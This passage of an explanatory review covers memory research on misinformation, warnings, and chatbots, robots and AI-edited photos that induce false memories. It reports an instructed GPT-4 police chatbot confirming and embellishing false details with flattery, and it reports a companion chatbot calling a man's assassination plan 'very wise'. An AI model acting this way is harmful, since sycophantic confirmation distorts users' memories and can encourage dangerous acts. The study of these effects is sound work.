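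*The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later*, a meta-analysis of this effect, notes that courts use these same statements about certainty, view and attention to judge whether an identification is credible. The effect also depends on who agrees with the witness. In a 2009 experiment that Wright and colleagues describe, students chose the wrong person from a line-up and were then told that either 97% or 4% of another group had made the same choice. High agreement made students think better of their own memories when the group was police officers, but agreement made no difference when the group was schoolchildren.

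In Wells and Bradfield's study, feedback changed people's confidence in a choice they had already made. Maria Zaragoza and colleagues tested in 2001 whether feedback also affects what people later remember of the event. Participants watched a film clip, and an interviewer then pressed them to make up answers to questions about things that had not happened in it. The interviewer told participants that some of the invented answers were right and responded neutrally to others. A week later, participants were more likely to remember an invented answer as part of the film if the interviewer had confirmed it, and they were more confident about it. They were also more likely to mention the confirmed answers unprompted one to two months after the interview.

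So feedback can make people more confident in an existing mistake, and it can also help turn a guess into a false memory. An agent that replies "yes, exactly" to a user's mistaken guess about Monday's work gives confirmatory feedback, though the feedback in these experiments came from people.

### Warnings after the misinformation

If people are misled because they don't notice a problem, pointing it out should help. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers in which participants received a warning after the misinformation and immediately before the memory test. Some of the experiments compared warned and unwarned groups directly, with these average results in percentages:

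| Measure | No warning | Warning before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original detail correct, control group | 74.7 | 71.4 |
| Original detail correct, misled group | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| False detail reported, control group | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| False detail reported, misled group | 42.3 | 28.5 |

Warnings reduced the misinformation effect on accuracy from 23.2 percentage points to 8.1, and the extra false reports caused by the misleading text from 24.6 points to about 9. Just over a third of the effect remained on either measure. Blank and Launay's more cautious main conclusion, that warnings reduce the effect to less than half its size, is based on odds instead of percentage points.

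Misled participants' accuracy was 11.8 points higher after a warning. Few of the experiments let participants answer correctly just by rejecting the false detail, and many required them to recall the original detail themselves. At least some participants must therefore have recovered a memory they would not have reported without the warning.

A warning could also make people distrust everything in a text, including the true details, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. In Blank and Launay's data, accuracy in the control groups fell by 3.3 points after a warning. That drop is small compared with the gain in the misled groups and could be due to chance.

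The averages hide a wide range. Some warnings had no effect, while others removed the misinformation effect entirely.

### Specific and general warnings

The warnings in these studies ranged from general to specific. Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982) told participants that the police cadet who had written the report was inexperienced and might have got some things wrong. Wright (1993) almost eliminated the misinformation effect by telling participants that the text contained one error and that the woman in the slides had not had any cereal with her breakfast.

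These warnings leave people with different amounts of work. Someone who is told that there was no cereal can drop that answer and try to remember what the woman did eat. Someone who is told that the report may contain errors has to question every remembered detail and work out whether it came from the slides or the report, which takes careful source monitoring.

Blank and Launay found no reliable difference between specific and general warnings, although one would therefore expect specific ones to work better. They had few studies to compare, and only two of the papers used warnings that named the false detail. In one of these, Eakin and colleagues (2003) found that part of the effect survived. They proposed that the false detail still blocked access to the original one, so people could know an answer was wrong without remembering the right one.

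Explaining the deception to participants looked more promising than pointing out the error. In three of the papers, the experimenters told participants before the test why the text contained misinformation and how the experiment worked, and no significant misinformation effect remained. Blank and Launay call this kind of explanation "enlightenment". Its advantage over other warnings was only marginally significant in their stricter analysis, and the evidence for it comes from only three papers.

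Warnings about other people's accounts have had equally uneven results. Meade and Roediger warned participants that the confederate's answers might give them false memories, but the confederate still influenced them. *Protecting against misinformation* tested three techniques on pairs who had seen different versions of a crime. An extended warning eliminated memory conformity, and the other two reduced it.

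*Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) is the most recent experiment on warnings and used a harder memory task. The 309 participants watched videos of four similar surveillance missions, then a video of someone else describing the first mission with some details wrong. A general warning reduced false reports on a recognition test, but not when participants had to recall the details. Participants also found it harder to resist a false detail that had appeared in another mission than one that was new. A user whose agent prepares a similar report every week might have the same trouble, since a wrong detail in a recap of one report could be a true detail of another.

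Specific warnings are rarely possible in practice, because the person giving one has to know what the witness heard and which part was false. So in *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, Spearing, Mah and colleagues tested instructions that could be used with real witnesses. The instructions reduced the effect and made confidence a better guide to accuracy.

When the error is known, repeating it in the correction seems to help. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* examined invented news stories in which a claim was later withdrawn. Readers relied less on the claim when the correction explicitly reminded them of it, probably because the reminder made the contradiction clear. These readers had not witnessed an event themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about witnesses.

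### Warnings beforehand

An advance warning can prompt people to compare a text with their memory while they are still reading it, so they may catch the false detail before it becomes part of their memory. Higham and colleagues (2017) suggest this is probably why such warnings work. Greene, Flynn and Loftus warned some people about the inexperienced cadet before they read the report and others afterwards. Only the earlier warning reduced the misinformation effect, and it did not eliminate the effect.

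The later warning in that experiment was mild, and in the pooled results above, later warnings often worked. The bigger drawback of advance warnings is that someone has to anticipate the misinformation. Police cannot easily warn a witness before she talks to a neighbour, but someone presenting a written account can put a warning at the top.

### When recalling the event first backfires

Recalling an event before encountering misinformation about it can make people easier to mislead, as Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) found in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*. They had expected recall to protect witnesses, because recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it (the testing effect).

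In one experiment, 36 students watched an episode of the television thriller *24*. Half then answered 24 questions about it without feedback, while the other half played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, everyone heard an audio recap that got eight details wrong. For instance, it said a terrorist had knocked out a flight attendant with a chloroform rag, when he had used a hypodermic syringe. On the final test, the students who had answered questions earlier repeated the false details about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. The increase was about the same in a second experiment with 60 older adults. The researchers later named this effect retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

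To find out why the early test had this effect, Chan and colleagues had another 48 students report everything they remembered for each question, whether or not they thought it was accurate. Students who had taken the early test recalled 21 percentage points more of the false details, but they recalled the original details about as often as the other students (54% against 52%). So the early test seems to have helped people learn the recap, perhaps because they knew from the questions which details to listen for. Chan and colleagues also argued that early recall had made the original memories more vulnerable, as reconsolidation theory predicts, but the evidence for better learning is more direct.

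Early recall is not harmful in itself. *Paradoxical Effects of Testing* (2011) reports that it can improve accurate recall as well as increase suggestibility. What matters is whether people treat the later account as reliable. Thomas, Bulevich and Chan (2010), in *Testing promotes eyewitness accuracy with a warning*, repeated the procedure with 80 students and warned half of them after the recap. The warning said that the experimenters had been unable to verify the recap, and that students should answer only from what they had seen. For the details that the recap had got wrong, the percentages were these:

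| Group | Gave the correct detail | Gave the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| No early test, no warning | 44 | 30 |
| Early test, no warning | 28 | 48 |
| No early test, warning | 58 | 19 |
| Early test, warning | 69 | 20 |

The early test made students less accurate if they were not warned and more accurate if they were. The warning did not mention any of the right answers, so students who had taken the early test must have still had many of the original memories, even though those who were not warned got only 28% of the answers right. For these unwarned students, the false detail seems to have come to mind so easily that they stopped looking for another answer. Their average confidence in false answers was 92 out of 100, compared with 58 for unwarned students who had not taken the early test. After a warning, the two groups' confidence in false answers was almost the same, at 61 and 63.

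Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) describes an experiment in which advance warnings reduced errors among people who recalled an event more than once.

An agent that asks a user what she remembers of Monday's work before giving its own account might therefore protect her memory or make a false recap more convincing, depending on whether she has reason to check the recap against her memory. The timing of the warning also matters. When it came 24 hours after the misinformation, people who had taken an early test could no longer use it effectively to keep false details out of their answers.

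## Do chatbots produce more false memories than written questions?

In the experiments on confirmatory feedback, a human interviewer told people that their wrong answers were right. Samantha Chan of the MIT Media Lab (not the Jason Chan who studied early recall) and colleagues, including Pataranutaporn and Loftus, had a chatbot do this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They compared it with a written questionnaire containing the same misleading questions. People who had talked to the chatbot reported more false memories a few minutes later. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to confirm false details and elaborate on them, so the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary chatbot would do.

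### The robbery experiment

The researchers recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a supermarket. Participants could not pause it. As a cover story, the researchers said they were studying what happens when people view footage of a crime. Participants then played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes before the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

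The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The other four misleadingly mentioned a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. A scripted chatbot asked a second group the same questions, moving from each answer to the next question without comment. A generative chatbot asked a third group the questions and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to respond to what people wrote. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. The control group skipped this stage.

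After another short break, everyone answered 25 new questions on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of these concerned the suggested details, such as whether the participant had seen the robbers arrive by car. The researchers counted any answer above 4 on these five as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the same questions again. The table gives the false-memory rates in percent and each group's lead over the control group in percentage points:

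| Group | Rate immediately | Rate after a week | Lead over control immediately | Lead over control after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8 | 20.4 | | |
| Survey | 21.6 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 |

On the immediate test, all three questioned groups reported statistically significantly more false memories than the control group, and the generative chatbot group reported significantly more than the other two questioned groups. The survey result is what we would expect from Loftus's barn experiment. The scripted chatbot's rate was 5.2 points higher than the survey's, which could easily be chance. The study therefore provides no good evidence that the chat window or the police label made a difference without the feedback, though groups of 50 are too small to rule out a modest effect.

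### Details and people

People in the generative chatbot group reported an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues sometimes incorrectly describe this figure as the share of users whom the chatbot misled.

The share of people who reported at least one false detail must have been much higher. Suppose 36.4% of the group had reported all five details and everyone else none. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average, would then have been about 2.4 details. It was actually 1.24, so many more people must have had false memories, and most of them fewer than five. The average and the standard deviation together give a lower limit (from a result known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality):

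share of people with at least one false memory ≥ 1.82² ÷ (1.82² + 1.24²) ≈ 68%

At least two thirds of the generative chatbot group therefore reported one or more false details. The control group averaged 0.54 false details per person. Since each person with a false memory adds at least one detail to the total, at most 54% of the controls can have had one.

The same confusion has affected accounts of an earlier experiment with a robot. In *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, 2023), a social robot occasionally gave people wrong information before a word recognition test. Of the words the robot had wrongly supplied, 77% became false memories. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Chatbot Errors Become Users' False Memories* (2023), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, wrongly reported this as 77% of users forming false memories.

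### Why the chatbot's lead shrank

The generative chatbot group's rate barely changed over the week, from 36.4% to 36.8%, but the control group's nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 20.4%. This reduced the gap between them from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The gap between the generative chatbot and survey groups also shrank by about half, from 14.8 points to 7.6. After a week, only the difference between the generative chatbot and control groups was statistically significant. The evidence that this chatbot misled people more than written questions did is therefore limited to the first few minutes.

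The control group may have made more errors because its memory of the video had faded. The first test may also have contributed, because asking the controls whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car first introduced them to the idea of a car. A week later, some of them may have remembered the car but not that it came from a test question.

Loftus's experiment with the baby carriage makes this more plausible. A week after the false presuppositions, her misled group reported an average of 29.2% of the absent objects, the same rate as Chan's survey group after a week. But her controls, who had not taken an earlier test about these objects, reported only 8.4%, compared with 20.4% in Chan's experiment. The misinformation effect was therefore 20.8 points in Loftus's experiment and 8.8 points in Chan's. The two experiments used different films and questions, so other differences could explain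 the gap. An extra control group that took only the delayed test would have shown how much the first test mattered.

Chan and colleagues interpret the generative chatbot group's steady rate as a sign that chatbot-induced false memories are more stable, perhaps because the conversation led people to encode the false details more strongly. Another possibility is that some of those memories faded while new ones replaced them. People in the control group initially did not accept 89.2% of the false details, and their rate later rose by 9.6 points, so on balance about one in nine of those details became a false memory. If the same share of initially unaccepted details had become false memories in the generative chatbot group, its rate would have risen by about seven points, but it rose by 0.4. Either explanation could produce this steady average, so we cannot tell from the averages which is right.

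If a user rates an agent's work right after discussing it with the agent, the immediate result is more relevant than the delayed one. But that result concerns memory of a robbery the chatbot had no part in, not judgment of the chatbot's own work.

### What the generative chatbot told people

In one published conversation, the chatbot asked the question about the security camera, and the participant replied "yes". The participant may not have thought about the car, since the question was about the camera. The chatbot said the answer was correct and repeated the whole claim, including the car. It added that the camera had probably captured "crucial footage of the robbers' vehicle" and possibly their faces, which could help to catch them, and called the participant's attention to detail "commendable".

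By the end of this exchange, the participant had read about a car three times, once in the question and twice in the reply. What looked like a police system had confirmed that the car was there and praised the participant for an answer that assumed this. The follow-up question was then about the car and didn't mention the camera.

Human interviewers can do all of this too, as the earlier experiments on presuppositions, feedback and repetition showed. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus said that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, whether a person or an AI does it. She also said that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept an answer, "true or false".

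The chatbot gave this feedback because the researchers had instructed it to. Their prompt limited GPT-4's assessment of each answer to 60 words. The chatbot was to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence" when an answer matched either the truth or the suggested false detail, and phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said" when it matched neither. In most cases, the prompt also required a detailed confirmation of events, which could include additional observations.

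In a second conversation, the chatbot asked about a robber with a tattoo, although none of the robbers had one. The participant was not sure there had been such a robber. The chatbot replied that the answer did not match "the records we have", that the tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. Afterwards the participant reported having seen a tattoo. This case alone cannot show that the reply caused the false report, since some people in the control group also reported false details.

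Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in their results. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to tell users what matches their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. This fits the car conversation, but in the tattoo conversation the chatbot contradicted a user who was right to hesitate, where a sycophantic chatbot would have accepted the doubt. The chatbot behaved more like an interviewer with a fixed and mistaken idea of the crime, who approves when witnesses agree and keeps pressing them when they don't.

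### Feedback or language model?

Unlike the survey, the generative chatbot had a chat window and a police label, and it confirmed, repeated and embellished what people accepted. The scripted chatbot had the same window and label, so comparing the two chatbots gives a better estimate of the effect of the generative chatbot's replies. The two chatbots differed by 9.6 points immediately and 8.4 points after a week.

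Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of using a language model. A human interviewer or a scripted chatbot could also have told people that their answers were correct and mentioned the car again. The researchers had no group that talked to a generative chatbot with neutral instructions. Their experiment therefore mainly tests feedback and repetition. A language model adds the ability to produce fitting replies to whatever people type, in any number of conversations, without anyone writing the replies in advance.

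The 9.6-point difference between the two chatbots is also statistically fragile. Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Chan and colleagues corrected for this and obtained a p-value of 0.04, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. Elsewhere in the paper they name a stricter correction, the Bonferroni method, which would raise the value to about 0.20. Under that method, the difference between the generative chatbot and the survey would remain just significant, at about 0.046. However, the researchers registered both predictions before running the experiment, so they did not find these differences by searching through the data.

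### Confidence and individual differences

Chan and colleagues report that people in the generative chatbot group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group. On the immediate test, the two groups averaged 1.02 and 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers scored each false memory by subtracting 4 from the person's answer. Only answers of 5 or more counted as false memories, so each one should score at least 1. An average of 0.475 is possible only if it includes zeros where there was no false memory. The average therefore rises when false memories become more common, even if nobody becomes more certain of them, and "twice as confident" may largely reflect the difference in how many false memories people had.

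The survey and scripted chatbot groups also scored higher than the control group, at 0.84 and 0.81, and the generative chatbot group did not score reliably higher than either. After a week, the generative chatbot group scored 1.12, reliably higher than the control group (0.68) and the scripted chatbot group (0.79). Confidence in true memories was similar in all four groups, averaging between 2.1 and 2.3 on the immediate test and falling slightly over the week.

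Age, gender and education weren't reliably related to the number of false memories, though the researchers had also predicted that they would affect how easily chatbots mislead people. How trustworthy people found the AI wasn't reliably related to the number either. People reported more false memories if they had less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI technology in general, or more interest in crime investigations. Chan and colleagues suggest that newcomers to chatbots are less sceptical of them, and that knowing about AI in general doesn't teach people how chatbots go wrong.

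These results are weak evidence about who is vulnerable. Experience with AI and experience with chatbots probably overlap a lot, and a statistical model that includes two overlapping measures can show opposite effects for them by chance. The published analysis also doesn't test whether any trait mattered more in one group than in another, so it can show which people made more errors but not which people a chatbot would affect most.

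### Conversations about an article

A later experiment from the same laboratory included an accurate chatbot, which makes it easier to separate the effect of false information from that of chatting. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 people on their memory of an article. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, each person read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. Participants then did a short unrelated task, and the researchers divided them into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. Two groups read AI-written summaries of the article, one accurate and the other misleading. The other two groups discussed the article with a chatbot using GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which gave one group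 only accurate information and the other a mix of true and false points.

Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points were real and five were false. Participants answered yes, no or unsure and rated their confidence in each answer.

The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories of any condition. People who talked to it also recalled the fewest true points, so the conversation seems to have made them lose accurate memories as well as form false ones. They were less confident in their true memories than people in the honest conditions.

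The result for the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say that it increased false memories, though less than the chatbot did. Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Both can be true if the summary group's average was higher but the difference was not significant. With 36 people per group, and scores that varied about as much as in the robbery experiment, two groups would have to differ by roughly 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. In the robbery experiment, which used groups of 50, the survey increased immediate false memories by 10.8 points. A summary that misled people as much as that survey did could easily have produced a non-significant result here.

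The finding on confidence differs from the robbery experiment, where people who had talked to the generative chatbot were as sure of their true memories as everyone else. There are two possible explanations, though neither has direct support. The robbery chatbot praised correct answers too, while the article chatbot mixed true and false points, which could leave people unsure of both. Some people may also have noticed that the chatbot contradicted the article and begun to doubt what they remembered, much as a warning can make people distrust true details.

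A conversation also differs from a summary in more than format, because a false point can come up several times and the user has to think about it to reply. An experimenter would need to control how often people saw each false point to find out whether conversation has an effect beyond repetition.

*Slip Through the Chat* did all its testing in a single session. In the robbery experiment, the chatbot produced clearly more false memories than written questions on the first test, but the difference was statistically unreliable a week later. The same could happen here. Hedrih points out that the participants also read only one article, which had no personal importance to them. Someone who cared about the subject might have checked a surprising claim elsewhere. Both chatbot experiments come from one laboratory, so a replication by another group would add more than a third experiment from the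 same researchers.

### Robots and other partners

If feedback and repetition explain most of the chatbot's effect, a machine should mislead people about as much as a person who behaves the same way. Two robot experiments by Huang and colleagues, with 120 people in total, support this. They used the social contagion method that Roediger, Meade and Bergman had developed with human confederates, and controlled exactly what the robot told people. The robot influenced participants as strongly as humans did, even though the false words had no emotional content to make them memorable. This comparison is more informative than the raw 77% figure.

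The researchers also had the robot warn participants that it had doubts about the information. A single warning had no effect on false memories. More frequent warnings about specific words made people more cautious overall, but they still formed false memories of those words. Warnings from experimenters usually work better. An agent that adds "I may be wrong about this" to its account of Monday's work may therefore do little to protect the user's memory of that work. Huang and colleagues recommend that conversational systems avoid giving uncertain information, or at least warn people often.

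People can be more selective about relying on a partner when they know how good the partner's information is. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* describes an experiment in which people took a memory test about household scenes with a simulated partner. People who had less time to look at the scenes remembered them less well. They relied more on the partner's answers if they believed the partner had looked for twice as long as they had, but not if they believed the partner had looked for half as long. The paper extends this work to knowledge offered by AI. An agent with a complete log of Monday's work would resemble the better-informed partner, and a user with a hazy memory would have good reason to trust it. That trust helps her when the agent's account is accurate, but it makes an inaccurate account more dangerous.

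Chatbots can also help witnesses remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) built a chatbot to take the brief first account that police would normally collect in person near the scene of a crime. Mock witnesses who gave an early account to the chatbot remembered more in a later, detailed interview with a person. The MIT chatbot, which had a similar format but was designed to supply false details and defend them, had the opposite effect on memory.

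### Errors that users bring with them

In both MIT experiments, the false details came from the researchers. Users also misremember things on their own, and a chatbot may then agree with them. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, considers both situations in a 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*. She makes a philosophical argument and did not run an experiment.

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that people do some of their thinking and remembering with the help of tools and other people. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in his notebook when he wants to go there. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler prefers to treat a tool's involvement in someone's thinking as a matter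 of degree, which increases the more they use the tool, trust it and adapt it to themselves.

People also remember things by talking to each other. A couple discussing an old holiday can fill gaps in each other's memories and correct each other's mistakes. But if they share a false memory, each may take the other's agreement as confirmation and become more certain of it. Osler argues that a chatbot can both store information, like Otto's notebook, and seem to confirm the user's version of events, like a conversation partner. Its agreement can feel like confirmation even to a user who doesn't believe it is a person.

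A friend might look doubtful or ask an awkward question, while a sycophantic chatbot agrees and elaborates. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had called his plan "very wise" and told him he was well trained. Clinicians later judged that he was psychotic. The case shows that a chatbot can go along with a serious delusion, but not what he would have believed or done without it. It also concerns a belief about who he was, which is very different from a healthy person's mistaken memory of an event.

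For ordinary memories, the closest experimental support is Zaragoza's study of confirmatory feedback, but her participants made their errors under pressure from the interviewer. A direct test of Osler's idea would record the mistakes people make unprompted, have a chatbot agree with some and respond neutrally to the rest, and compare people's memory for the two sets a week later.

Making chatbots less agreeable might reduce the problem, but users may object. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* describes the backlash in August 2025 against a less sycophantic version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI then promised to make "warmer and friendlier".

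Osler also imagines a version of Otto who asks a chatbot to list his favourite places in New York. The chatbot has access to his past conversations and usually gets the list right, but this time it adds a nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art". Otto then wanders around Manhattan looking for a museum he seems to remember. At this point he may only have a false belief about his own preferences. If the chatbot also shows him a generated photo of himself at the museum, Osler suggests, he may come to remember a visit, including what he saw and felt there.

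## Do AI-edited photos and videos change what people remember?

In 2002, psychologists tested something like Osler's imagined photo of Otto in a museum that doesn't exist. They showed adults fake childhood photos of themselves in a hot-air balloon, and half of the adults came to remember something about the ride. More recent experiments with AI-edited photos and AI-generated videos have also produced false memories, but a short written description often misleads people just as much.

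### The balloon ride that never happened

For *A picture is worth a thousand lies*, Wade, Garry and Read (2002) recruited 20 young adults through relatives, who secretly supplied childhood photos and confirmed that the person had never been up in a balloon. The researchers used Photoshop to paste each participant and a family member into a picture of a balloon. They then interviewed each person about the fake photo and three real ones, three times over one to two weeks. When people could not recall an event, the interviewer had them close their eyes and imagine being back there, and told them to keep trying to remember it at home every night.

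None of the 20 participants remembered the ride when they first saw the photo. By the end of the first interview, 7 remembered it at least partly, and by the third, 10 did. Only 4 of these 10 had clear memories, meaning they claimed to remember the ride itself and added details the photo did not show. The other 6 described things like their feelings or who was there. One participant had "no memory whatsoever" at first, but later said the ride took place at a local school and cost about $10, and was fairly sure their mother had taken the photo from the ground. On average, the 10 were 44.5% confident that the ride had happened, compared with 90.8% for the real events that participants recalled.

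No control group did the imagination exercises without the photo, so the photo may not account for the full 50%. But the result seems to hold up. In a Scandinavian replication, *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues found that nearly half of the participants claimed to remember the fake event.

### Photographs compared with words

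In 2005, Garry and Wade gave some people the fake balloon photo and others a short written description of the ride. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) reports that 80% of those who read the description formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw the photo. Garry and Wade thought this was because a description leaves readers to imagine the balloon, the weather and the view. What they imagine draws on their own lives, so it can later feel familiar and be mistaken for a memory. A photo already supplies many of these details.

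Descriptions do not always mislead people more than photos do. Garry and Wade's description named the participant's hometown, which may have made it more convincing. Wade, Garry and colleagues used a 45-word description without the hometown in *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, and found no such advantage at the first interview. Their 53 participants received both the description and the photo, but in different orders. By the end, people who had read the description first were more likely to report images or memories of the ride. About half of them noticed that the photo did not match what they had imagined; one had pictured a much smaller basket. Most of those who noticed still reported false images or memories. Noticing a contradiction usually protects people from misinformation, but these people were comparing one false version of the ride with another.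 In Osler's example, Otto reads about the museum before he sees the photo, which is the more misleading order.

A photo can also encourage a false memory without showing the false event. *Time to rewrite your autobiography?* (Wade and Laney, 2008) describes an experiment in which adults heard a false story about how they had once put Slime, a gooey green toy, in a teacher's desk. Of those who heard only the story, 23% formed a false memory of the prank, compared with 65% of those who also received their real class photo from that year. The photo may have made the classroom and the teacher easier to picture.

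### The 2025 experiment with AI-edited images

In the balloon studies, researchers tried to plant a memory of a whole event. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI edits could change people's memory of details in pictures they had already seen. It came from the same MIT laboratory as the robbery experiment, and Loftus was again a coauthor. A preprint (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and results in detail.

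The researchers showed 200 people in the United States 24 photos for about five seconds each. The photos included politicians shaking hands, views from a trip and a wedding. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before viewing a second set, which differed between four randomly assigned groups of about 50. The control group saw the original photos again. A second group saw AI-edited photos, a third saw five-second videos that an AI tool had made from the originals, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited photos.

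The researchers edited only 12 of the 24 photos. Among other things, they changed a woman's expression and a runner's ethnicity, removed signs of melting ice, and added a military vehicle to one scene and a stop sign to another. Afterwards, everyone answered one question about each original photo, such as whether the bride had been smiling. A copy of the photo with the important part masked accompanied each question. Participants could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory. These are the results for the 12 photos that had an edited version:

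| Second set | False memories out of 12 | False-memory rate (%) | Lead over control (points) | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos (control) | 2.27 | 18.9 | | 4.54 |
| Videos from originals | 2.84 | 23.7 | 4.8 | 4.38 |
| Edited photos | 3.77 | 31.4 | 12.5 | 5.03 |
| Videos from edited photos | 4.64 | 38.7 | 19.8 | 5.41 |

People who saw videos of edited photos had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, and people who saw edited photos had about 1.7 times as many. Both increases were statistically significant, but the increase for videos of the original photos was not. The four groups did about equally well on the 12 photos that the researchers had left unchanged, so the differences probably do not come from one group having better memories than another.

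Editing a photo had a larger effect than turning it into a video. Editing raised the false-memory rate by 12.5 percentage points in still photos and 15.0 points in videos. Turning a photo into a video raised the rate by 4.8 points if the photo was original and 7.3 points if it was edited, but neither increase was significant. However, people who saw videos of edited photos gave significantly fewer correct answers than people who saw the edited photos (43.8% against 53.9%), so video probably does add to the effect of an edit.

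The evidence on confidence is weaker. Participants in the strongest condition were 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as the control group, a difference of less than one point on the seven-point scale. Edited photos did not reliably increase confidence. Confidence scores varied about twice as much in the control group as in the group that saw edited photos. This could have happened if the researchers gave a zero to anyone who had no false memories, as they seem to have done in the robbery experiment. Those zeros would exaggerate the difference in confidence.

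### Which edits misled people most?

The effect appeared in photos of daily life, news photos and documentary photos, with four edited photos of each type. The researchers also compared edits to people, objects and surroundings. The false-memory rates in percent were:

| What the edit changed | Control | Videos from originals | Edited photos | Videos from edited photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0 | 24.0 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
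| Objects | 15.6 | 18.7 | 20.9 | 36.7 |
| Surroundings | 9.5 | 16.0 | 24.8 | 33.3 |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that memories of surroundings are the most vulnerable to distortion, because false memories of them rose most relative to the control group. The preprint puts this ratio at 2.2, but the averages it reports give 3.5. Both ratios are large mainly because the control group had so few false memories of surroundings. Measured in percentage points, edits to people increased false memories most, by 22.8 points in photos and 26.3 in videos. Edits to objects increased them by 5.3 points in photos and 21.0 in videos.

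These comparisons all rest on very few photos. The percentages are possible only if each category contained three photos, which leaves three of the 12 edited photos uncategorised. Calculated from the overall totals, the false-memory rate for those three was about 31% in the control group and 39% in the group that saw videos of edited photos. This 8-point gap is far smaller than the gap in any of the three categories, so a different selection of photos could have produced a noticeably different result.

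Younger participants had slightly more false memories, about one more for every 30 years' difference in age. Wylie and colleagues found the opposite when they combined earlier studies of misinformation. Familiarity with AI filters and distrust of the media made no reliable difference.

### What the comparison leaves open

The figure of 2.05 probably overstates the misinformation effect because the control group saw the original photos twice, which makes it a consistent condition. A group that saw the originals once and no second set would have been a better baseline.

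The first full stop-sign experiment, in 1978, also used a consistent condition and produced a gap of 34 points in correct answers. The gaps here were 12.2 points for edited photos and 22.3 for videos of edited photos. The tests and materials differed too much for a precise comparison, but these figures give no reason to think that AI-edited pictures mislead people more than a single misleading question did.

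Participants knew that AI had been involved but had little reason to be suspicious. The researchers told them at the start that they would see "filtered" versions of the photos and give feedback on the filter. The second set was labelled "AI-enhanced image". Someone who took this to mean better colours or a sharper picture would still trust the photo to show what was there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that labels alone may not be enough to prevent false memories. But they showed the label to every group, including the control group, so we can't tell from their experiment whether it helped. We also can't tell whether a more informative label would work, such as one saying that AI had added a vehicle.

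The procedure also made it easy to confuse the two viewings. People saw two nearly identical pictures on the same screen a few minutes apart, then a masked copy that could have come from either. One sample question referred only to "the picture", so some people may have given a correct answer about the wrong one. Others may never have noticed the bride's expression in the first photo and sensibly relied on the second. As with the hammer and the screwdriver, a wrong answer doesn't show that the edit damaged an existing memory.

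The experiment took place in one short session, so it does not show whether the false memories lasted. The pictures also had no personal meaning for the participants. A bride remembers much more of her own wedding than a stranger who looked at a photo of it for five seconds, and she might notice that the edit had changed her expression. But she may look at the edited photo for decades without seeing the original again.

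### Deepfaked film remakes

Pataranutaporn and colleagues had no group that read about the false details instead of seeing them. Murphy and colleagues did compare video with text, using deepfakes, videos in which AI has replaced one person's face or voice with another's. Their 436 participants read short descriptions of six film remakes, four real and two invented, and also watched a clip for three of them. The clips of the invented remakes were deepfakes that internet users had made for fun.

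Participants then answered whether they had seen or heard of each remake. The percentages who claimed to know the invented ones were:

| Invented remake | Description only | Description and deepfake |
|---|---|---|
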